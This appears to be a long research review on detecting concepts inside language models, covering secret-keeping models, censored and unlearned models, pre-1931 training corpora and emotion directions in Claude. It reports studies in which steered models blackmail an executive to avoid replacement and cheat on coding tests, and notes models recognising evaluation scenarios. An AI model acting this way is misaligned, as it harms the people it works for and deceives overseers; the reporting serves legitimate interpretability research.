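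The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe could still pick out the secret word from the oracle's activations far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of the oracle's training from its middle layers, the word became more probable in its answers again. So the oracle had come to withhold a word it represented, much like the model it was reading. A likely reason is that traces of "leaf" were present in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle could ignore them without making its answers worse.

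Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly from the secret-keeping models' activations, even when the models were answering unrelated questions. But the training and test examples came from the same 20 models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than a concept such as leaf.

According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), activation oracles could read secret words only from a run of neighbouring layers, and the position of that run differed in each of four models. Even at the best layer, their accuracy was between 33% and 56%.

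### Models that nobody built to keep a secret

All these models were trained to hold back a word. Several studies have looked for the same pattern in models without this training, mostly by telling them not to mention something.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave ordinary Llama, Mistral and Gemma models prompts such as "describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear." Llama used the forbidden words in none of its answers, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention the concept. Probes still detected the concept much more strongly under the ban than when the prompt didn't mention it, though less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. Answers under the ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden topic. A model told not to mention self-harm, for instance, often wrote about crisis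 management and safety planning.

However, the prompt itself mentions white bears, so a probe should find some trace of them. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried prompts that banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming it. The probes still found the concept, but the description conveys it almost as clearly as the name. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show what these representations do while the model writes.

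*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most of the nine models tested, an instruction not to mention a word made that word more probable afterwards. This may be because the instruction contains the word, and language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their input.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, for very large prime numbers and included the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When they asked whether it had taken a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever piece of mathematics. A second model, trained to answer questions from the first model's activations, reported the shortcut much more often. However, it read the activations from the message that contained the shortcut, so it could have found the shortcut there whether or not the first model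 had used it.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested three small models on a case closer to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The models read descriptions of 200 everyday objects, with the names left out. Afterwards, their activations resembled those for the right name more than those for comparable names. Copying the activations from a description into a prompt that lacked one also made the right name more probable. A third method, which inserted the activations into a different prompt and read off the next token, did little better than chance. A researcher who used only that method might have missed what the other two detected.

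Sometimes a model couldn't produce the name but could still pick the right description out of four. Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the model's activations for a description and its paraphrase agreed less in these cases than when naming succeeded. They agreed about as well in Phi-3-mini, the largest of the three models. Agreement may have been lower in a second model, and the result for the third was unclear. The Phi-3-mini result suggests that an ordinary model can represent a thing well and still fail to name it without any suppression, but the results for the other two models don't support this.

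The best example of suppression in models that researchers didn't train for the experiment involves facts rather than single words. Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics and counted how many known facts appeared in the answers. Ten answers per question from the smaller model contained 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics, its answers contained 73%. The extra training could hardly have taught the model those facts, so the model must have had them already.

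Sparse autoencoders, which had helped with the hidden words, were of little use here because most of the features they found only reflected the words in the text.

People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a model has a particular word in mind because it says so. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which chat models hosted a game of hangman, which requires the host to choose a word and stick to it. After some guesses, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted the letters so far. A host with a fixed word would confirm only that word. Standard chat models of all sizes couldn't do this reliably. Even if a model settles on a word in its hidden reasoning, chat systems normally discard that reasoning between turns. Models did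 much better when they could keep private notes. The Taboo models don't need notes because their training fixed the word.

It is still unclear how often an ordinary model has a concept active but leaves out the word. In the Taboo experiments, the researchers trained models to do this, and Casademunt and colleagues chose the 100 questions with the least accurate answers from a pool of 960. The experiment on factual questions by Gekhman and colleagues comes closest to measuring a rate, though it also concerns facts rather than words. For 56% of their questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer first. In the rest, the model may not have had the answer, or the probe may have missed it.

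## Language models whose training text lacked the word

The hint-giving models learned the word "smile" long before they learned to withhold it. A model whose training text lacked a word for a concept is more like a person whose language has no such word. In both cases, the word's absence is not evidence for or against having the concept.

This difference from suppression also affects what researchers can find inside the model. The logit lens could pick out "smile" because Gemma had a token for it and had learned when to use it. A model that never read a word may have no token for it, or may have one it never learned to use. If the logit lens doesn't find the word in such a model, that is no better evidence that the model lacks the concept than the word's absence from its answers.

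How closely a model resembles a person who lacks a word depends on what researchers remove from the training text. If they delete only the word and keep phrases that describe the thing, the model has a lexical gap, like English speakers with no word for a sister's husband. If they delete every sentence containing the word, the model also loses much of what those sentences would have taught it. If they delete the whole topic, the model has neither the word nor a description, like George Washington with sushi. Most experiments remove more than the word, so a model may fail because it lacks information about the thing rather than the word for it. A person can also learn about a thing by seeing and handling it, while a model trained only on text has only the remaining text.

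### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

The most systematic filtering experiments are about grammar. In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove the sentences that contain a certain construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that construction. Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 features of English grammar. They tested the models on pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

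*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these removals generally had modest effects. The models must have learned the constructions from other sentences, but the experiment didn't show which ones.

To find them, Dai's team trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sentence were missing from its training text, without the cost of retraining it each time:

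change in error on the test pairs ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

N is the number of training sentences. The vector g gives how the model's error on one training sentence changes with each parameter, and q gives the same for its error on the test pairs. H describes the curvature of the overall training error. A sentence gets a high score if learning from it also reduces the errors on the test pairs. The researchers had to approximate H, and they adjusted the scores so that a few sentences with very large effects wouldn't dominate.

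For each construction, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained the models and tested them on pairs they hadn't used for scoring. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points. It fell by a median of 0.3 points when they removed the sentences chosen for a different construction, so the removed sentences helped with a particular construction, not just with grammar in general.

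In another comparison, limited to the five constructions that were common enough, removing 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction itself.

Some of this evidence was not very indirect, though. For agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows, the filter removed only sentences with nouns from the test's list. A sentence containing "with those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence, although it shows the same pattern with a different noun. The largest drops also tended to come from constructions the models had barely learned in the first place.

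Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found less ability to generalise. A person who reads that someone with an unfamiliar name "helped his friend" will expect "himself" rather than "herself" in a later sentence about him. To test whether models make such inferences, the researchers added sentences with invented words to the training text, a small sample of Wikipedia, and repeated each sentence up to 100 times. The models could learn how an invented word behaves from sentences identical to the test sentences. For some kinds of grammar, they failed to learn it from sentences with the same structure but different surrounding words, and they rarely learned it when the structure differed too.

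The two results are compatible because Dai's models had thousands of relevant sentences made of familiar words, while each of Oba's invented words appeared in very few different sentences. A model that has to work out a rare concept from scattered hints may be closer to Oba's case.

These experiments show that a model can learn an ability from text that doesn't demonstrate it directly, as it would have to do to form a concept without the word. But a model could follow a rule of grammar without having a concept of that rule, just as most English speakers say "this sketch" without any concept of agreement between determiners and nouns.

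Grammar is also unusually easy to recover. Every sentence uses grammar, so removing one construction from the training text leaves a great many related ones. Far fewer sentences relate to a specific topic such as carburettors, so removing a word for one of their parts would leave less related text to learn from.

### talkie, a model of text from before 1931

Researchers can remove thousands of concepts from a model's training text at once by using only text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Digital computers didn't exist yet, so the text had no descriptions of them for talkie to learn from.

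For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests on average, but the two models were similar on the core tests of language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half the gap.

Bad transcription may explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts, transcribed either by people or by conventional scanning software. Models trained on the software's transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on the human ones, and simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. So if talkie fails at something the twin can do, the cause could be garbled text rather than a missing concept.

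The team behind talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, hoped to release a successor at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and no successor seems to have appeared by early December.

The date limit is also imperfect. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. According to Levine and colleagues, the current version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training text through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

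*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another way later text got into the training data of a similar model, TypewriterLM. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so volumes published decades later can pass a date filter. The researchers traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such a volume.

They also tested several historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. When answers had to include the correct year, the chat version of talkie got 34.5% of the events before its cutoff right and none of the later ones. With looser marking, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

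Leakage is probably higher than 0.9%, because talkie also fails to recall many events from before 1931. If it recalls leaked events about as often as older ones, then roughly 1.7% of the later events leaked (0.9 / 53.3). The share could be higher still, since a leaked fact probably appears less often in the training text and is harder to recall.

Before its chat training, talkie got only 2.9% of the earlier events right under the strict marking. The chat training presumably taught it more about answering questions than about history, so testing only the first version would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

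But chat training can also bring in modern ideas. Levine's team used one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern ideas out by building every training answer from the words of a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help select the examples and write some of the questions.

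### Writing Python from examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and included a few solved problems in each prompt. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

The historical models did far worse at writing programs than models trained on web pages, which include code, though the historical models improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

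The most interesting answer involved a cipher. The prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, going back to the start after z. If x is the position of a letter, counting from 0 for a to 25 for z, the program computes:

encoded letter = (x + 5) mod 26

The model had to write the program that decodes the message. It copied the encoding line and changed the plus to a minus:

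decoded letter = (x − 5) mod 26

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, but the model could easily have succeeded by luck in 100 attempts. A model that makes the right change in only 3% of its attempts will get at least one correct answer in 100 attempts about 95% of the time. People also wrote about ciphers long before 1931, so the answer is better evidence that the model has a concept of decoding than a concept of a program.

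With much more training, talkie can write programs that fix real software. The model card for *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version trained further on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. This version solved an average of 4.48% of 446 tasks over five runs. A version of the modern twin with similar extra training solved 5.75%, or about six more tasks per run, according to the *talkie-web-coder* page from Featherless, the hosting company.

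Both scores are low, so the test may hide a larger difference between the models. Still, talkie seems to have nearly caught up with a model whose training text covered computers from the start. By then talkie had trained on a huge amount of code, so the result shows that it could acquire the relevant concepts, but not that it had them beforehand.

### What would count as a concept of a computer program

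Asking talkie what a computer program is would mostly test its vocabulary. In 1930, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations, and "program" meant a printed guide to a concert, so a model might reasonably define a computer program as a timetable for office staff.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) studies a model trained on text from before 1875. When asked about the word "computer", the model ended up describing a "hypertrophied lung". The paper traces this answer from calculation to statistics, then to statistics of births and deaths, and finally to disease, and treats it as a reasonable inference from the text of the period.

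The model may simply be weak. Luo and colleagues tested TimeCapsuleLLM, which has the same cutoff and may well be the same model or a closely related one. It got none of the 394 questions about events before its cutoff right under the strict marking. The answer about the lung is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained on old text could understand what a computer does.

A fairer test would avoid the word and describe the thing in language that talkie has read. For example, the prompt could describe a machine that carries out a written list of simple steps, in order and without any judgement of its own, and that does different work when someone gives it a different list. The researchers could then ask questions like these:

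- Which of these works in the same way: a roll for a player piano, the punched cards of a loom, a photograph?
- What happens if two of the steps change places?
- Will the machine ever stop if the last step sends it back to the first?
- The machine gave the wrong total. Which step is at fault?

A model that reliably answered new questions of this kind could sort and reason about programs, whatever it called them. To test memory as well, the researchers could introduce several lists early in a long prompt and ask about one of them much later.

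The description might give the model the concept, so the researchers should also ask some questions without it. They could give the piano roll and the loom cards as examples and see whether the model picks out other things that work the same way. If it does, it probably had something close to the concept already.

Even if talkie succeeded without the description, the idea might have come from its training text, which may include the notes Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on how to program Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. The modern twin should get the same questions in the same old-fashioned wording, because if it fails too, the questions may be too hard for a model of that size.

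### Unlearning and relearning

Filtering is expensive because researchers have to train a new model for every concept they remove. An alternative is unlearning, in which they train a finished model further to stop it from using certain information. Unlike a filtered model, an unlearned model once had the information, and the extra training may have removed it or only taught the model not to show it, which is another form of suppression. Removal and suppression can produce the same answers.

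One way to tell them apart is to see how easily the model relearns what it lost. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this idea on himself in the nineteenth century. He memorised lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. He usually needed less time than at first, so some memory must have remained even though he couldn't produce it. For a language model, the saving could be defined as:

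saving = 1 − (examples needed to relearn / examples needed to learn for the first time)

A filtered model can be used to measure how many examples it takes to learn a concept from scratch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filtered model needs 1,000 examples, while an otherwise identical unlearned model needs 50 to use the concept again. The unlearned model needs 95% fewer examples, so unlearning has probably left most of the concept in place. If it needed 950, that would be only 5% fewer.

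Quick relearning without this comparison is weak evidence, because a model can also quickly learn a new concept made up of concepts it already has.

The modern twin's first training included code, so it should have had a head start over talkie, but its lead was small after 100,000 examples of extra training. To measure how much less extra training the modern twin needed, researchers would need to compare the models much earlier, before both had learned most of what they could from the examples.

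Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) tested unlearning without a filtered model. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly lost facts, then asked about other lost facts that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught the models those facts, so the models must have still contained them. The same reasoning applies to the honesty training that brought back facts in the censored Chinese models.

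Filtering seems to remove information more thoroughly. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before training and found that the resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so they were able to understand the facts they lacked. The same could easily be true of a model that has never read about some everyday concept.

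### Training a model without text about consciousness

A chatbot's claim that it is or isn't conscious is little evidence either way, because its training text includes so much of what people say about consciousness. In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test to get around this problem. The test measures how readily an AI system understands ideas that seem to come from inner experience, such as a mind leaving its body or swapping bodies with someone else. The most demanding version looks for signs that the system arrives at such ideas by itself. This works only if the system has not learned them from people.

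No ordinary language model has been trained on text that lacked the word. In September 2026, researchers were discussing a proposal to train a large model on text stripped of all mention of consciousness and similar ideas.

If a language model's training text lacked the word "conscious", researchers couldn't just ask it whether it was conscious, because it wouldn't understand the question. They would have to use ordinary words to find out whether it shares some of people's odd intuitions about their minds. For instance, they could ask whether two people could call the same things red and yet see different colours, whether someone could wake up in another person's body, or whether a man who mistakes a mirage for a lake is also wrong that he seemed to see a lake.

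The main difficulty is deciding what to remove. A sentence like "She wondered whether he remembered her, and pretended not to care" contains no philosophical terms, but it describes thoughts and feelings that other people can't see. Novels, letters and news reports contain many such sentences.

If the researchers remove all the passages related to consciousness, the model loses a large part of what people write and may no longer understand the questions about mirages and other people's bodies. If they keep those passages, the model could form the concept from them, much as Dai's models learned constructions from related sentences. Removing only the word "consciousness" would achieve even less, since "awareness", "feeling" and many other words would remain.

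A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to an unrelated concept, such as love, and see how much of it a model recovers. Few people would conclude that a model was in love because it had worked out the concept from stories about jealousy and marriage. If models recover the concept of consciousness about as easily as that of love, the result measures how well they rebuild missing concepts from context.

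If the model recovered the concept of consciousness much more easily than the control concept, that would be more interesting, but the reason could still be that the filter left more evidence for it in the training text. Several control concepts would therefore be better than one, ideally including some that come up in stories as often as people's thoughts do.

The researchers would also have to avoid drawing strong conclusions from single answers. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that people could mistake a model's false or unverifiable statements for signs of consciousness. This risk is especially high with a filtered model, which will often guess about things it has never read about. If the model seems to remark on a discovery about its own mind, the remark should count as weak evidence unless the model makes similar remarks consistently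 and uses the idea correctly in new cases.

Even a consistent result would mainly be evidence about the model's concepts, because a model could have a concept of pain without ever being in pain, and the reverse could be true of an animal. No results from this kind of training seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A sensible first experiment would be to train a small model without text about love, to see how much of the concept it still learns before anyone pays to train a large one.

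## Whether a decoded pattern is a concept or a vocabulary

Keeping a word out of a model's training text is hard, but researchers can easily keep it out of the text that a trained model reads during a test. Suppose a model reads a story that never uses the word "desperate", and its activations still show a pattern for desperation. This doesn't prove that the pattern represents the concept and not just the word, because the story still contains the words that usually go with "desperate", and those may be enough to produce the pattern.

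### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this design on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write twelve short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances instead.

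The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed the direction for an emotion e as:

direction for e = (average over the stories about e) − (average over all the emotions)

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people with problems. Finally, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues without emotion, found the main ways those activations varied, and removed these from each direction.

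The directions worked on new text. The "sad" direction was strong when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning, and the "afraid" direction was strong when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat. The messages did not name the emotion.

### What steering changed

The researchers steered the model with the directions to test whether they affect its behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the activations' usual size raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it to zero. These runs used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

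In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" direction and about 70% of the time when they added it.

These results are good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but they don't fully settle whether the directions represent concepts. The "desperate" direction also makes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more probable, and a model that has just written something frantic may then act that way. In the blackmail runs, the steered model's reasoning became frantic. But in one example of cheating from Sofroniew and colleagues, the steered model wrote calmly throughout and still cheated. In that case, the direction seems to have changed what the model did without much changing its vocabulary.

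The effects may also differ between models. In Claude, adding a direction that was positively correlated with the model's preferences, such as "blissful", made it prefer an activity more. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiment with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found the opposite. The correlation between how well an emotion predicted preferences and how steering with it changed them was 0.85 in Claude and −0.96 in Llama. But Llama's preferences moved by only a few points, on a scale where Claude's had moved by hundreds. Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average.

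### The same test with static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this decoding requires a language model. The comparison used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a story about a river as in one about a loan. A program computes these vectors based on which words tend to occur near each other in a large collection of text.

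Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, which discards their order, then used these averages to build directions for twelve emotions in much the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues had. The test stories were on topics not used to build the directions.

The usual score for this kind of test is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen story about desperation scores higher on the "desperate" direction than a randomly chosen story about some other emotion. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

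With the static vectors, the average AUC was between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on which of three tables Barenholtz used. Naming the emotion is harder than this comparison because the right direction has to score higher than eleven others. With the static vectors, it still did so for 41% to 51% of the stories. Random guessing would be right for about 8%, and always choosing the most frequent emotion would be right for 11%.

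Barenholtz also built the directions without stories, using the static vector of each emotion's name instead. That gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 and the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time. So the words in a story about desperation are, on average, close to the word "desperate", even though the story never uses it.

The sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published show why. One story about desperation has a lawyer, a threatened arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Another has a bounced rent cheque and a pawn shop. Three of the five samples about calm use the word "steady", and in two of the five about surprise a character's jaw goes slack.

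A language model that has to avoid a word might rely on stock signs like these more than people do, so Barenholtz ran the test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. It fell only slightly, to between 0.78 and 0.81, after Barenholtz removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form.

Banning a word leaves in place the words that usually appear with it, and these carry most of the same information. The Yucatec Maya speakers who distinguished disgusted faces from angry ones without separate words for them could look at photographs, but a model reading a story has only the remaining words.

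Barenholtz ran this test on stories that a Qwen model wrote from Anthropic's instructions, because Anthropic has published only samples of its own stories. The result is strong evidence that the ban doesn't achieve its purpose, but it doesn't show how well static vectors would do on Anthropic's stories, or how much better Claude would do on the Qwen stories.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which several methods sorted the same descriptions into ten emotions. A classifier that used only weighted word counts was right 54.6% of the time, and the best probe on a language model's layers was right 63.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the word counts achieved more than four fifths of the probe's improvement over chance.

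This would not much surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who wrote that a simple embedding model might organise the emotions in a similar way. They relied on other tests to argue that the directions represent more than words.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) checked this prediction. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, found no breach of the ban in a sample of 300, and used the stories to build directions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell also built a comparison set of directions from Gemma's input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. In that set, "afraid" and "scared" were already almost identical, and the main difference between the emotions matched people's ratings of how pleasant they are fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48. Two thirds of the way through the model, the correlation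 was 0.72.

Intensity, which separates being furious from being annoyed, was different. Its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.18 in the input vectors but 0.67 in the later layer, so the model's layers must have added most of this information. However, intensity appeared clearly only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, and Hollowell doesn't count the result as replicated. The result may also depend on the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compares directions built from two sets of stories in two other models, and Hollowell reports that the correlation for intensity was about twice as high with one set as with the other.

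### When the words hardly change

Static vectors can't explain a difference between two texts that use nearly the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues had already compared some texts like this. In one test, a user writes that they have just taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction grew stronger and the "calm" direction weaker just before the model's reply.

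A table of word vectors has the same entry for "8000" whether the number counts milligrams or steps. To find the message alarming, a reader has to combine the number with the drug. Between versions of a similar message with 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference in fear at the number itself, and the difference grew in later layers.

Context had a similar effect on whole sentences. In two versions of a prompt, a user described an anniversary party in the same words, after saying that their marriage had been going really well lately in one version and really badly in the other. In the later layers, the "happy" direction remained stronger during the description of the party if the marriage was going well. In other prompts, two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, even just as "her", the direction for that person's emotion became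 stronger.

The small Llama model also gave similar results with changing numbers. Hong measured four emotions in each of six scenarios where a number changed. The emotion changed in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 cases, well above the 12 expected by chance, though the four measurements within a scenario are not independent.

These results are the best evidence that the emotion directions respond to more than vocabulary. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test these results or the steering results.

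### Places and dates

Emotions may be a special case, since people express them partly through their choice of words. Barenholtz therefore looked at geographic location, which seems to have little to do with style. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict coordinates from a Llama-2 model's activations as it read place names. They did the same for the years historical figures died. The probes were accurate, and many readers took this as evidence that the model has something like a map and a timeline.

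The score here is R-squared, which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

Averaging the static vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of about 0.5. But this method can't tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used static vectors for particular places and people, computed from Wikipedia. Each of these has the associations of one known place or person. All the methods in the table made predictions for the same names:

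| What the probe used | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error in location | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static vector for the known place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,450 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 760 km | 0.82 |

For years of death, the static vectors did about as well as Llama. For places, Llama's R² was only about 0.1 higher, but its typical error was less than a third as large. The comparison somewhat favors the static vectors, because each one is already matched to a specific place or person, while Llama has to infer from the name alone which Paris, for example, is meant.

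Knowing only which country each place is in is also enough for a high R². Guessing the average location of that country's places would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Word associations are a good guide to a place's country, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and neighbours. Even associations with spelling help indicate location. The names of places further east have static vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of places further west are closer to the names of American universities.

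If a model has a map, a probe trained on some regions should also locate places in a region it hasn't seen. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth. Every method did worse than guessing the average, with an R² between −0.94 and −0.03. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, the probe on Llama predicted years of death with an R² of 0.19, and the probes on static vectors scored below zero.

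The failure on new continents is weaker evidence against a map than it looks. If the country alone gives a nearly perfect score, a probe will mostly learn to recognise countries and may ignore finer information that would carry over to a new continent. One of Barenholtz's results suggests this happened. The ordinary probe ordered places within a country poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 from north to south and 0.23 from east to west. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama has some information that these static vectors lack about where places lie within a country, but not enough to show that it has a map.

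### Pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of painful situations from similar sentences about other things, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. The AUC on held-out natural-language sentences was between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with static vectors, so most of the separation was again available from the words.

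Tagliabue and colleagues got almost the same result from their own static test. But they also found that the direction was stronger when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering, a difference the static vectors did not reproduce. To check that this didn't just reflect the wording, they changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". Although the words had hardly changed, the direction's rise above neutral conversations fell by about half.

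This is good evidence that the direction depends on who is speaking about whom, but it is less clear that the direction represents pain. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. A concept of pain should cover a kidney stone no matter who has it. The researchers were looking for something closer to a state of being in pain, where it makes sense to distinguish oneself from others. But they took their readings just before the model replied, and they acknowledge that this test can't separate the model's own pain from that of whoever is about to speak.

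### How to tell a concept from word associations

A better test of a concept would start with texts whose words match exactly. For desperation, a model could read these two passages:

- The tenant begged the landlord to wait. Then the tenant sat down.
- The landlord begged the tenant to wait. Then the tenant sat down.

Both passages contain the same words, so any average of their static vectors is the same. If the "desperate" direction is stronger at the last "tenant" in the first passage, the model must have represented who was begging. Researchers could use many such pairs to rule out explanations based on word position.

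Most collections of text can't be matched this closely. In those cases, researchers should run static vectors on the same texts and report both scores. Barenholtz recommends this for every decoding result, and it is easy to do because it needs no access to the model. Both the size and the nature of the model's advantage matter. A model that puts more places in the right country may only have richer associations of the same sort, but one that can place an unfamiliar town between two others has something more like a map.

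The test cases should also come from a new kind of situation. Anthropic's 100 story topics are nearly all about family, work, school, neighbours and possessions, so a story on an unused topic from the list will share much of its vocabulary with the others. Researchers could build the "desperate" direction from stories about debt and eviction, then test it on stories about shipwrecks and failed harvests. Some companion words, such as "begged", would still appear in both sets, so the static comparison would still be necessary.

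Finally, researchers should change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the right way. They should compare this with an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance will affect a model. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows why decoding can't replace this test. The researchers built directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Using these directions alone, a probe could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. But removing the directions reduced the models' own accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions and disturbing the activations by the same amount. On film reviews the extra loss was about half a point, which could be due to chance.

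A small loss means that a probe's 90% is a poor guide to how much a model relies on what the probe found. It doesn't prove that the models ignore these emotions when they judge a tweet, since the same information may be available in other directions.

Tagliabue and colleagues come closest to combining these checks. They used static vectors, nearly matched wording, and conversations unlike the sentences they had built the direction from. They also steered three Qwen models with the direction, and the models chose harmful actions far more often than when steered with random directions of the same size. Their experiments leave it uncertain which concept the direction represents.

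### Associations as part of a concept

One reply to Barenholtz is that rich word associations may be part of having a concept. Someone who didn't know that debt, eviction and begging go with desperation would hardly have the concept of desperation. Davidson tied the concept of a tree to other beliefs about trees, and a learner with only text could pick up many of those beliefs from the words that occur near "tree". On this view, the static vectors' success shows how much of a concept ordinary language contains, and learning a concept from language doesn't count against a model.

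The two sides are closer than they may seem. Sofroniew and colleagues write that models learn "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion". Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't show that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them.

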